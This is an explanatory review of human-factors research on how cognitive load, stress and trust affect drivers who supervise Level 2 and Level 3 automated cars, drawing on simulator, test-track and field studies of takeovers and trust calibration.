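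To measure how supervision itself affects cognitive load, a researcher can keep the car's behaviour the same and change only what the driver has to do. Figalová and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with 30 people who had never used automated vehicles. On a test track near Stuttgart, each person made three 17-minute trips in a prototype based on the Volkswagen Golf VII, one driving manually, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3. In both automated trips the car followed the same route at the same speeds, 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. Drivers had to supervise constantly at Level 2, but at Level 3 they could relax unless the car signalled them to take over, which it never did.

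Participants rated mental demand at an average of 6.8 in manual driving, 7.4 at Level 2 and 3.8 at Level 3. The difference between manual driving and Level 2 was not significant, but Level 3 was clearly less demanding than either. Since the car drove the same way at Levels 2 and 3, most of the load at Level 2 probably came from having to supervise it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because about seven minutes into the Level 2 trip the safety driver made the car drift slowly out of its lane. This may have raised the ratings, especially for frustration. The drift also tested whether people were watching, and six of the 30 didn't notice it. The participants had no other task and a safety driver beside them, so someone commuting alone probably wouldn't supervise more closely.

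The EEG results are harder to interpret. Figalová and colleagues played drivers a stream of beeps mixed with unexpected sounds, such as laughter or a helicopter. The P3a response to the unexpected sounds averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3. If a weaker response always meant higher load, Level 3 would be the most demanding, but drivers rated it the easiest. Figalová and colleagues think a person who is steering pays more attention to outside sounds because they are more useful. Vasta and Biondi nevertheless treat the weaker response at Level 2 as a sign of higher load, which is another reason not to rely heavily on their average for physiological signals.

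The companion paper *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports brain-wave results for 23 people. The data evidently come from the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence. At Level 3, drivers had weaker theta waves and stronger alpha waves than in manual driving, and they rated themselves as slightly sleepier. Level 2 did not differ from manual driving on any of these measures. Removing the duty to watch therefore lowered load, but within 17 minutes it had also begun to cause the drowsiness found at the low end of the U-shaped curve.

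A newer simulator study shows where people look when they have automation but nothing else to do. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator built around a Peugeot 308. The data date from the Covid-19 pandemic, so they are older than the publication date suggests. The share of time drivers spent looking at a tablet beside the wheel was about 1.6 times as high in automated mode as in manual mode, but the share they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ reliably.

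The tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming hazards and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so drivers who looked at it may well have been checking on the car. Cai and colleagues contrast their set-up with research in which drivers had other tasks. In one such study, by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road in automated mode and 75% in manual mode. This difference between the studies fits the idea that drivers look away mainly when they have something else to look at, but it is weak evidence because the studies used different equipment. Cai and colleagues did not report load, so we can't tell from their results how demanding it was to keep watching.

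Outside experiments, drivers also choose when to switch the automation on. Vasta and Biondi single out a 2023 study by Cooper and colleagues in which 30 people drove Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. When drivers were free to choose, their load was no different with the automation on than with it off. However, the researchers judged load from signs of fatigue on video, a rough measure that could easily miss a difference of the size Stapel and colleagues found.

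The first link of the account is therefore only partly right for the driver approaching the roadworks. If she has been watching closely in heavy traffic, she probably has slightly less spare capacity than if she had been driving, and she may not realise it. If her attention has wandered, her load has been low and will jump when she sees the cones. In either case, the traffic and the roadworks are likely to add more to her load than the automation does.

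It is uncertain how much of this applies to new cars. The Autopilot that Stapel and colleagues tested in 2017 required hands on the wheel and changed lanes only when the driver started the manoeuvre. Rules that UN delegates endorsed in 2026 allow a Level 2 car to start overtaking by itself. An attentive supervisor then has another manoeuvre to check, perhaps with little warning. But if newer cars also make fewer mistakes, drivers may check them less, and that alone could lower their load.

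## How do high load and stress impair a driver's decisions?

The second link in the account is that high load worsens a driver's decisions, partly by causing stress. Experiments support this for decisions that take deliberate thought, but much less for well-practised reactions. The evidence on stress is limited.

### From noticing to acting

Before the driver brakes for the lorry, she has to notice it, understand the situation, predict what her car will do, choose a response and carry it out. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time*, describe a similar sequence for a distracted driver who receives a takeover request. She looks up, updates her understanding of the situation and selects an action. Meanwhile, she moves her hands and feet back to the controls. Thinking and moving draw on different resources, so she can do both at once, and load could slow her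 judgement without slowing her return to the controls.

Drivers under high load find it harder to notice things they aren't expecting. In simulator experiments for *Load theory behind the wheel*, a thesis on drivers' attention, people missed more unexpected sights and sounds when they had a lot to take in. A demanding listening task also made them more likely to miss an animal at the roadside, even though the task didn't require them to look at anything.

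It also matters how noticeable the problem is. In a study by De Winter and colleagues, drivers who had a second task throughout still reacted quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car. But they often did nothing when the automation switched off just before a red light. By then it had slowed the car to 11 km/h, so drivers may have assumed it was about to stop.

Watching a situation develop helps drivers understand it quickly. Zeeb and colleagues gave 89 people a visual task in a simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway. The vehicle in front changed lanes at the last moment, revealing a broken-down vehicle. A line of passing cars blocked the next lane, so drivers had to brake rather than swerve. Those with the riskiest pattern of glances reacted later than the others and more often inappropriately, although they got their hands and feet ready just as quickly.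 However, drivers chose how often to look up, so the risky group may simply have been less careful people.

Prediction may be especially vulnerable to load. *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator study by Baumann and colleagues in which drivers met an obstacle hidden round a bend. Drivers doing a cognitive task responded later than drivers without one when a road sign warned of the obstacle, but not when there was no sign. The loaded drivers apparently made less use of the sign to prepare, but could still react to the obstacle. The cones and conflicting lines at the roadworks are the same kind of warning as the sign.

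Researchers know least about how load affects a driver's choice, because they usually see only the action that follows. A driver who brakes too late for a lorry may have chosen badly, or may have noticed it too late to have a good option.

### Deliberate control and practised skill

In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) propose the cognitive control hypothesis, which holds that load impairs only the driving tasks that need cognitive control, meaning deliberate mental effort, and leaves automatic ones alone. A task needs this control when it is new, or when the same cue calls for different responses at different times. It becomes automatic if the driver practises it often and the cue nearly always calls for the same response. In the experiments they reviewed, load consistently harmed unpractised or variable tasks, but left well-practised,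 consistent ones unaffected and sometimes improved them.

The hypothesis would be circular if researchers called a task automatic just because load did not harm it. Engström and colleagues avoid this by predicting which tasks are automatic from how practiced and consistent they are.

A driver following another car only sometimes has to brake when its brake lights come on, so responding to them takes some control. When the car ahead grows rapidly in her view, she nearly always has to brake, and this response is largely automatic. In a simulator study by Muttart and colleagues, the car in front braked with its brake lights switched off, and load had no effect on drivers' braking unless something further up the road had warned them.

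This difference could also explain why studies disagree so much about how far load delays braking. In six studies that Engström and colleagues discuss, the delay ranged from about 50 to 1,500 milliseconds. Most of the variation depended on the headway, which is the time gap to the car ahead when it began to brake. With headway in seconds and response time in milliseconds, the best-fitting lines were:

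response time without load = 445 × headway + 286

response time with load = 882 × headway − 112

Subtracting the first from the second gives the delay due to load, which is 437 × headway − 398 milliseconds, with headway in seconds. Load adds only about 40 milliseconds at a headway of one second, but about 480 at two seconds and about 910 at three.

The delay grows with headway because loaded drivers tend to wait until the car in front looms before they react. At a short headway, the car looms almost at once, and loaded drivers react to that as quickly as anyone. At a longer headway, looming takes time to build up, and an unloaded driver can react to the brake lights before then.

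Engström and colleagues turned this into a simulation in which the driver gathers evidence, A, and brakes when it reaches 1. The evidence grows at this rate:

dA/dt = (w₁ × looming) + (w₂ × brake lights) + c + noise

Here, looming is the speed at which the image of the car ahead expands in the driver's eye. The brake-light term is 1 from the moment the car ahead brakes. The weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how automatic each response is, so w₁ is large and w₂ is small. The extra push, c, comes from cognitive control, and the simulation sets it to zero when another mental task is using that control. The brake lights then contribute little, and A rises mainly once the car ahead looms.

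The pattern fits the hypothesis well, but it comes from only ten comparisons, and some of the headways are estimates. In several studies, researchers also told participants to brake as soon as the car ahead did, which is not how people normally drive. All of this research is about manual driving.

If the hypothesis also holds for supervising automation, load should impair judging an automated car's behaviour much more than keeping in lane. The task is new to many drivers, and practice may never make it automatic because the cues are inconsistent. A car that has not yet slowed for a queue usually, but not always, brakes in time. A driver under high load at the roadworks would therefore make less use of the cones and of her car's failure to slow, and would react only when the lorry looms. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity would fall, which by itself leads to late rather than needless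 braking.

Cognitive load may impair even practised skills such as steering. In a University of Leeds experiment reported in *Cognitive Load During Automation Affects Gaze Behaviours* (Wilkie, Mole and colleagues, 2019), 20 people sat in a simulator while the car drove round a bend and drifted 2.5 metres from the centre of the road. Two tones signalled when to take over and steer back. When participants also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of speech, they steered in the right direction but not far enough. They looked around less under load, but they still steered too little when asked to fix their eyes on a point in the road, so narrower gaze cannot fully explain the effect.

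Steering back to the centre seems like a thoroughly practised skill. It may be less practised when the driver has just taken over and must correct an error they did not make, in which case the hypothesis still stands. Otherwise, the hypothesis overstates how well automatic skills hold up. Each trial lasted only 20 seconds and the drivers knew what was coming, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be on a real road.

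### How load affects requested takeovers

Researchers have mostly studied load by asking people to take over and timing them. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, counting from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first action. Comparing conditions within the same studies gave these average differences:

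| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with both hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all the conditions together in a statistical model, tasks that loaded working memory had no significant effect on takeover time. Drivers seem to lose more time to putting down a phone and finding the wheel than to mental load.

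Takeover time is a poor measure of ability, though. Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time, probably because they used the extra seconds to check their mirrors and get comfortable. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average takeover time of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported.

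A review of 100 articles includes results that separate the effect of a mental task from that of road difficulty. In 2016, Körber and colleagues had younger and older drivers take over in light, medium and heavy traffic, with and without a phone conversation. Averaged across these groups, the conversation added only about 0.15 seconds to takeover time, while going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.95 seconds. In one group, drivers on the phone were slightly faster.

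Load had clearer effects in an experiment by Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*. Drivers were less ready to take over and performed worse when load was high, warning time was short or oncoming traffic was heavy. When load was low, drivers in heavy traffic paid more attention to their surroundings and responded faster. Spare mental capacity may matter most in difficult road conditions, because drivers can use it to prepare.

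Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as drivers get more time than they need, but get worse again when the warning comes much too early. Drivers may then lose alertness or mistake the warning for a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which people under high load and time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In a second experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers can also reach the wheel on time without being ready to use it.

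In one study, 79 people rode in a simulated car at 120 km/h. Most were writing an email, reading the news or watching a video when the car asked them to take over, while a control group of 11 had no other task. In one takeover, the lane markings faded on a curve and drivers had four seconds before the automation switched off. A gust of wind then pushed the car sideways.

Drivers in all groups put their hands on the wheel about equally fast. Over the next ten seconds, however, those who had been reading strayed an average of 0.28 metres from the lane centre and those who had been watching a video 0.29 metres, compared with 0.20 metres in the control group. Some drivers never intervened before the automation switched off. Among those who did, video watchers took 3.0 seconds and the control group 1.9 seconds.

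An extra eight or nine centimetres is not much on an ordinary motorway lane. The tasks also took drivers' eyes off the road, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of mental load. But it supports the idea that distraction impairs what drivers do after they reach for the wheel, not the reach itself. Drivers also judged the problem poorly. They rated email as the most distracting task, yet those who felt most distracted in this takeover did not perform measurably worse than the others. However, with around 20 drivers in each group, the experiment might have detected only a large difference.

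Most of this research shows slow or clumsy responses when drivers had to take over. It does not show that load causes unnecessary interventions. Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers that followed a request or a critical event, so their figures exclude drivers who braked for no good reason.

One result from Zeeb and colleagues hints that load could have the opposite effect. In the last takeover of their 2016 experiment, the car slowed to 80 km/h about a kilometre before roadworks closed its lane. In the control group, 36% of drivers took over before the car asked them to, compared with 11% of those writing an email, 5% of those watching a video and none of those reading. The undistracted drivers presumably expected the lane closure. But that 36% was only four people, and they would have had to change lanes soon anyway, so their early takeovers were not clearly unnecessary.

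### Whether stress adds to the problem

Because stress depends on whether a driver thinks she can cope, researchers have to measure it separately from load. One tool for this is the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which drivers fill in before and after a drive. It has 12 subscales that combine into three scores:

- **Engagement** covers energy, motivation and concentration.
- **Distress** covers tension, mood, anger and the feeling of being in control.
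- **Worry** covers self-consciousness, self-esteem and intrusive thoughts.

Each result is the questionnaire score after the drive minus the score before it, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before. Drivers fill in the questionnaire after the drive, so it doesn't measure how they felt when they decided to brake. Heart rate gives a continuous record, but a faster pulse may come from load or movement instead of stress.

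Heikoop and colleagues used both measures with nine trained drivers who supervised a Tesla on British motorways. Worry fell in both drives. Distress was 0.38 standard deviations above its starting level after the first drive and 0.34 below it after the second. Two drivers accounted for the rise in the first drive, and distress fell slightly on average among the other seven. Average heart rate dropped from 71 beats a minute in the first drive to 66 in the second, close to a normal resting rate in both. The drop may not mean that the drivers were getting used to the car, since heart rate also tends to fall during long manual drives.

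Drivers who reported a higher load did not always report a larger rise in distress. One driver rated their load at only 5% after the first drive but reported a rise in distress of 1.69 standard deviations. Another gave the highest load rating of any driver, 45%, but reported a rise of only 0.67 standard deviations. Two drivers are too few to establish a pattern.

Stress also doesn't seem to have caused many takeovers on these drives. The nine drivers overrode the automation 13 times, six times because Autopilot failed to anticipate merging traffic and only twice because they did not trust it. An ordinary driver might find the same trip more stressful, because these drivers had a professional safety driver beside them and another car to follow, which left them with fewer decisions to make.

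None of the studies described here tests whether load harms drivers' decisions through stress. Heikoop and colleagues measured load and stress but did not test decisions, and Zeeb and colleagues tested takeovers without measuring stress. To show the effect, a study would have to raise drivers' load, measure their stress before they decide, and show that the stress made their decisions worse. Ideally, it would also change stress while keeping load the same, for example by telling only some drivers that a safety driver could brake for them.

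*Attentional Overload, stress, and simulate Driving Performance* (Matthews, Sparkes and Bygrave, 1996) examined whether overload affects stress-prone drivers more than others. The study combined a simulated drive with a grammatical reasoning task and reported no pattern of interference between the two. Even if overload had affected stress-prone drivers more, this would have shown only that some people cope with it less well, not that load had made them stressed.

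Stress plausibly causes bad decisions. Liang and colleagues point out that very high arousal (the body's and brain's level of activation) can impair performance, and give overreaction under stress as an example. They also report that drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time, especially if they are sensitive to risk. But a driver with three seconds to act also has less time to look around, which could make her brake too hard even if she stays calm.

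### Monotony and too little load

Having too little to do can also slow a driver's responses. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue (exhaustion from high load or long, monotonous monitoring) from drowsiness (a strong urge to sleep). Fatigue often lowers arousal, and if this lasts long enough, the driver becomes drowsy.

The psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed another reason in 2002. In their theory of malleable attentional resources, a person's mental capacity temporarily shrinks when a task demands little of it. If the automation then fails, even a situation that is not especially demanding could overload the driver, although she would have managed it if she had been driving all along.

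An experiment by Neubauer and colleagues, which Zeeb and colleagues describe, fits this theory. Using a phone made people slower to brake in an emergency during manual driving. In automated driving, people using a phone reacted faster than people with nothing else to do, perhaps because the phone kept them alert.

This could also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found no overall effect of mental tasks on takeover time. If a task makes a bored driver more alert but overloads a busy one, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Comparing drivers with and without a task may therefore underestimate how much load harms performance in heavy traffic, because drivers without a task are not always at their best either.

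High load and drowsiness are different problems, even when both make a driver slow to react. In *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, Markkula and Engström (2017) describe them as having opposite effects on lane keeping. A phone call might keep a driver awake on an empty motorway, but if it continues when she reaches roadworks, it will take up capacity she needs to judge whether the car will brake.

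## Does load change how well a driver's trust fits the car?

The third link in the account is that high load stops a driver's trust from matching what the car can do. Load could plausibly do this by interfering with learning. But the direct evidence is limited, comes mostly from people doing flight-like tasks on a computer, and includes results in both directions. Drivers' trust can also be badly calibrated without high load, because of what the car happened to do while they were watching.

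### How drivers learn what a car can do

A driver has expectations of the car before her first drive, perhaps from advertising or a friend who owns one. Once she is using it, she compares them with what the car does. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a simulator study from South Korea, describes trust as settling while the car behaves as expected and changing when it does not. If our driver expects the car to slow for the cones and it does, she has little to learn. If it brakes a second later than she expected, her trust should probably fall a little, at least for roadworks.

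To learn from the roadworks, she has to notice what the car did, judge what the situation called for, remember what she expected and work out what the difference means. The last step can be hard. The car may have braked late because it did not recognise the cones, because it handles slow lorries badly, or because it always brakes later than she does, which was safe here. Each explanation should change a different part of her trust. People sometimes draw a broader conclusion than they should. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a review of 96 studies by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), describes one by Holländer and colleagues in which the failure of one part of a system lowered people's trust in all of it.

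High load could interfere with every step. A driver on a difficult phone call may not notice how close the car came to the cones. The research on braking suggests that she makes less use of warning signs, so she may not have a clear expectation to compare with what happened. She also has little capacity left to work out why the car braked late.

Whether a driver under cognitive load trusts the car too much or too little depends on what she misses. She will keep trusting it too much if she misses its close calls, and too little if it once frightened her badly and she then misses the next fifty smooth stops. On this reasoning, load mainly slows her learning and leaves her trust near where it started. An experiment that compared only average trust with and without load might therefore find no difference, even if load had made calibration much worse.

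The effect of load on trust also depends on where the load comes from. A phone call leaves a driver less capacity to learn about the car, while a driver who is busy checking the car's every move is collecting the evidence she needs to judge how far to trust it.

### Measuring the fit between trust and ability

Because a trust rating alone cannot show calibration, Wischnewski and colleagues left out studies that measured a change in trust without establishing what the system could do. They started with more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, none of which was a field study. These studies measured calibration in three main ways, and an invented example shows the problems with them. Suppose two drivers estimate how often the same car copes safely:

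| Situation | How often the car copes | First driver's estimate | Second driver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open motorway | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Heavy traffic | 90% | 98% | 87% |
| Roadworks | 70% | 94% | 87% |

The most common method is to check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. The first driver passes this test because she trusts the car least where it performs worst. Yet she overestimates its reliability by 24 percentage points at roadworks, where a mistake would matter most. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison shows only that people can tell two systems apart.

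Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability. The first driver's correlation is 1 because her estimates fall in proportion to the drop in the car's reliability, even though they fall only a fifth as far as they should. The second driver's estimate is almost exactly right on average if the three situations are equally common, so a single question about overall trust would make her look well calibrated. But her estimate doesn't change with the situation, so it can't help her judge when to watch more closely.

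The third method compares what people did with what they should have done. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each one themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Because the researchers knew how reliable the aid was, they could work out how many images a person should hand over. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that measured reliance this way. They warn, however, that people may hand over more just to reduce their workload, which makes the method particularly risky for studying load.

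Trust ratings and takeover choices can also lead to different conclusions about the same people. For *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of an automated car in difficult situations. Each session began with ten videos, in which the car always succeeded for one group and always failed for the other. In the next 20 videos, it failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session. Each video paused before the car reacted, and the students said whether they would take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer, and then they rated their trust.

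The students' trust ratings followed the car's accuracy closely, whichever ten videos they had seen first. Their choices about taking over did not vary detectably with accuracy, but did depend on the first ten videos. Students who had started with ten successes made choices that matched the car's later behaviour more often, while those who had started with ten failures changed their minds more often. One likely reason ratings and choices differed, which Ayoub and colleagues also raise, is that the students rated their trust after seeing the result but had to choose before it. A supervising driver must always decide before seeing the result, so even ratings that follow past results perfectly may be a poor guide to how well she will judge the next situation.

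*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) also found that trust questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly. In this simulator study, 30 young men rated their trust before driving in a Level 2 mode and a fully automated mode. Tang and colleagues measured how much the men looked at the instruments, how quickly they braked and how well they told real hazards from false ones. Initial trust did not reliably predict how any of these measures changed between modes, and the changes were almost unrelated to one another. With only 30 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

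The third of those measures, sensitivity (d′), was 0.81 at Level 2, where the men had to monitor the car, and 0.28 in the fully automated mode. Sensitivity arguably reflects what matters in a supervisor better than a trust rating does, but it also depends on eyesight and attention. A low d′ could mean that a driver misjudges the car or did not see the hazard.

### Three explanations of the link between load and trust

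If drivers with high load report low trust, either could cause the other. Some researchers have instead found that people under load trust automation more.

Load might lower trust because the car looks less competent in complicated scenes, where it may hesitate at cones, brake late or briefly follow the wrong lane marking. But roadworks are harder for the car, so a driver who trusts it less there may be better calibrated. An experimenter who raises load by adding traffic or roadworks changes the car's task as well as the driver's. To find out whether load itself distorts trust, she has to raise load in some other way and keep the automation equally reliable.

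Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) tested how load affects trust in an automated aid, though not with drivers. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) describes their experiment. People used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a screen while the aid, which was right 70% of the time, warned them of faults on four engine gauges. When the target needed more frequent corrections, people rated the aid lower for how well it performed and how it worked, although its reliability hadn't changed. They also looked at the gauges less often, according to *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020). Karpinsky and colleagues thought people misjudged the aid because they saw less of what it did. This fits the idea that load interferes with learning, and shows that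 the result can be lower trust.

Load might instead raise trust because people need the help. Sato and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people and told half of them that they would have to do it again if they performed badly. (This was an empty threat.) Ratings of the aid's performance moved in opposite directions in the two groups:

| Group | Trust in the aid's performance, low load | Trust in the aid's performance, high load |
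|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

The data were 4.6 times as likely if the effect of load depended on the threat as if it did not. That is reasonable evidence that load affected the two groups differently, but the evidence for a change within either group was weak. Across both groups, the data were about four times as likely if load had no effect on this kind of trust as if it had one. The paper's title therefore overstates how general the finding is.

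A bigger problem is that the high-load condition may not have been very demanding. People rated their workload at 51.7 under high load and 49.8 under low load, on a scale from 6 to 126. They looked back at the target slightly more often when it was harder to control, so the change had some effect on attention. But Sato and colleagues acknowledge that extra joystick corrections mostly require movement and may add little cognitive load. Having to repeat an experiment is also a mild risk compared with crashing a car.

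Other results are inconclusive. In one experiment, people building pyramids with a robot trusted it more when cognitive load was high. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) found that changing how often people were interrupted affected their response times but not their trust. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study by Guznov and colleagues in which higher workload made people rely more on a system, but reliance can rise while trust stays the same.

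If load raises or lowers trust in an aid that hasn't changed, people are responding to something other than its ability, but their calibration need not get worse. Someone who trusted the aid too little would be better calibrated if load made her trust it more.

The remaining explanation is that distrust raises load, rather than the reverse, because a driver who distrusts the car watches it harder. The most relevant driving evidence comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (a different group from the other Zhangs above). They put 48 people who had never used an automated car in a simulator in Dalian, China. The car drove itself along a monotonous motorway for 30 minutes while a tablet in front of the driver played either variety shows or the news. Occasionally a picture of a pedestrian appeared beside the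 road, and the driver had to brake.

Zhang and colleagues split the drivers into two equal groups by how much they trusted automation before the drive. On a ten-point scale, the low-trust group rated the mental demand of the drive at 5.6 on average and the high-trust group at 3.8. Ratings of effort differed by a similar amount. The high-trust group also spent more time watching the videos.

The low-trust drivers responded to the pictures of pedestrians faster and more accurately than the high-trust drivers. This seems to contradict the ratings, because drivers with less spare capacity should respond more slowly. But the test probably measured where drivers were looking more than their spare capacity, since they had to see the pictures to respond and the high-trust group was often watching television. A tone or a buzz would have been a better test because drivers could notice it wherever they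 were looking.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the low-trust group had larger pupils, which would suggest higher load. But this difference appeared only in the first ten minutes, and pupil size did not differ reliably between the groups over the whole drive. The statistics reported for the difference are also inconsistent, because the F value of 0.536 corresponds to a p value of about 0.47, not the 0.0038 they give. Looking at a bright tablet could also have made the high-trust drivers' pupils smaller.

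The ratings are therefore the main evidence from this experiment. Drivers rated their trust before setting off, so load during the drive cannot have caused the original difference in trust. But drivers were not assigned to trust or distrust the car, so another trait could explain both their trust and their load. Nervous people, for example, might distrust automation and also find most things tiring.

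Wischnewski and colleagues describe a related experiment by Lee and Moray, in which a simulated industrial plant had a persistent fault. Operators trusted the automation less but performed as well as before, apparently by working harder. Here too, it is hard to say whether distrust created the extra work or the fault did so directly. Similarly, a driver whose car drifts towards the lane markings may trust it less and work harder because she keeps having to correct it.

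### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the car's ability, the driver's load and the driver's initial trust independently. They could use two versions of a simulated car, one that copes with 95% of roadworks and another that copes with 70%. Half the drivers would do mental arithmetic over a headset, which adds load without changing the traffic or taking their eyes off the road. The researchers could set initial trust by telling some drivers to expect faults and others to expect a reliable car. Just before each set of roadworks, drivers would estimate how likely the car was to cope. A detection-response task would measure their load throughout.

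The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Load lowers trust | Drivers doing arithmetic give lower estimates for both cars |
| Load raises trust | Drivers doing arithmetic give higher estimates for both cars |
| Low trust raises load | Drivers who expect faults respond more slowly to signals, even without the arithmetic |
| Load slows learning | Drivers doing arithmetic take longer to tell the good car from the bad one |

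More than one of these could be true. A final drive without the arithmetic would show whether any effect lasts. If the drivers who had done the arithmetic now gave the same estimates as everyone else, load had affected only their judgement while they were doing it. If their estimates were still wrong, load had probably affected what they learned.

Such an experiment would have its own problems. Asking drivers for estimates makes them think about the car more than they otherwise would. A simulated car that fails in 30% of roadworks also fails far more often than most people would tolerate, but a realistic failure rate would require far more driving.

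### How trust changes during a drive

Experiments that follow trust over time show that it can change quickly. The four described here also show that trust can rise or recover without any clear improvement in calibration. None of them measured cognitive load, so they cannot show whether load affected these changes.

In a German simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. After each overtaking manoeuvre, they rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. For half of them, nothing went wrong, and their average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7. For the others, the car developed a fault halfway through, alerted the driver and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre and reached 6.0 by the seventh.

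Requests to take over also affected trust, which dipped after the first request and then recovered. After a second request near the end of the session, trust fell in both groups and had not recovered by the final rating.

Drivers who had seen the car break down ended up trusting it about as much as those who had not. The experiment did not set a correct level of trust to compare with the ratings, so it is unclear whether this quick recovery was good calibration. If the breakdown was a fair sign of how often the car fails, the drivers who saw it regained their trust too quickly. But they had also seen that the car could stop safely when something went wrong, which is a good reason to trust it.

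A second experiment by the same researchers, with 47 people, tested whether a fault damages trust less when drivers expect it. The researchers told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a fault and safe stop during practice. Learning about the faults did not noticeably lower trust before the main drive. When the fault occurred in that drive, their average trust hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among participants who had received no explanation or practice, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13. This fits the idea that trust changes when the car does something unexpected. However, the two groups had only 12 and 11 members, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice.

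In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, 26 students in a Level 3 simulator looked for circles on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. It did so four times, always in this order: for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing the road. The researchers split the students into two groups according to their trust after a practice drive. By the third takeover, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale in the group that started low, and by 0.69 points in the group that started high.

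The paper interprets this as calibration, but the car's ability never varied, so the study couldn't test whether trust changed with it. The students may have become better calibrated or just more confident. The larger rise in the low-trust group is also partly expected by chance, because people who score unusually low on one questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between. The same effect could explain why the trust gap between the two Dalian groups narrowed during the drive.

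The students found more circles in the tablet task as the session went on, and those who trusted the car more tended to find more. Their takeover reaction times did not change significantly, although the data are consistent with a slowing of nearly half a second. The researchers did not measure workload, so it is unclear whether trusting the car made the tablet task easier or whether students who found the task easy had more reason to be pleased with the car.

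A 2026 simulator study in Japan is closer to our driver's situation because it used a Level 2 car. The 55 participants had never driven with such a system and received a briefing of about five minutes that covered either the bare minimum, how the system worked, or what its limits were. After a short practice, they supervised the car for 15 minutes on a motorway. The vehicle ahead then braked harder than the automation could, and the car asked them to take over.

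On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 54 at the start, 58 after the briefing and 69 after the practice. It was still 68 after the main drive, even though the drive ended with an emergency the car could not handle. Perhaps participants gave the car credit for warning them. Or their trust may have risen during the 15 smooth minutes and then dropped. The study could not detect this because participants did not rate their trust just before the emergency.

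The type of briefing made no detectable difference to how trust developed, but it may have affected how quickly people took over. Those who had learned how the system worked took over in about 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those who had learned about its limits. The groups were small, with 15 to 20 people in each.

Participants whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.30). If growing trust does let attention drift, drivers notice less of what the car does as they trust it more. Reducing the load on these drivers would not help them learn what it does, because they already have spare capacity and are using it to think about something else.

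### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did not act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes the clearest case of poor judgement that high load does not explain. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes.

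The researchers conclude that a driver who sees a threat must also understand that she needs to act. After half an hour without a problem, these drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Some may also have been looking at it while thinking about something else, which the direction of their gaze can't rule out. Neither explanation requires high load. The drivers also made the opposite mistake to the one in the account, leaving the car alone when they should have braked.

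Watching more carefully during those 30 minutes might not have corrected their expectations. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 situations. A driver who pays perfect attention through 100 situations still has about a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. She can observe the car accurately and still learn very little about when she will need to intervene.

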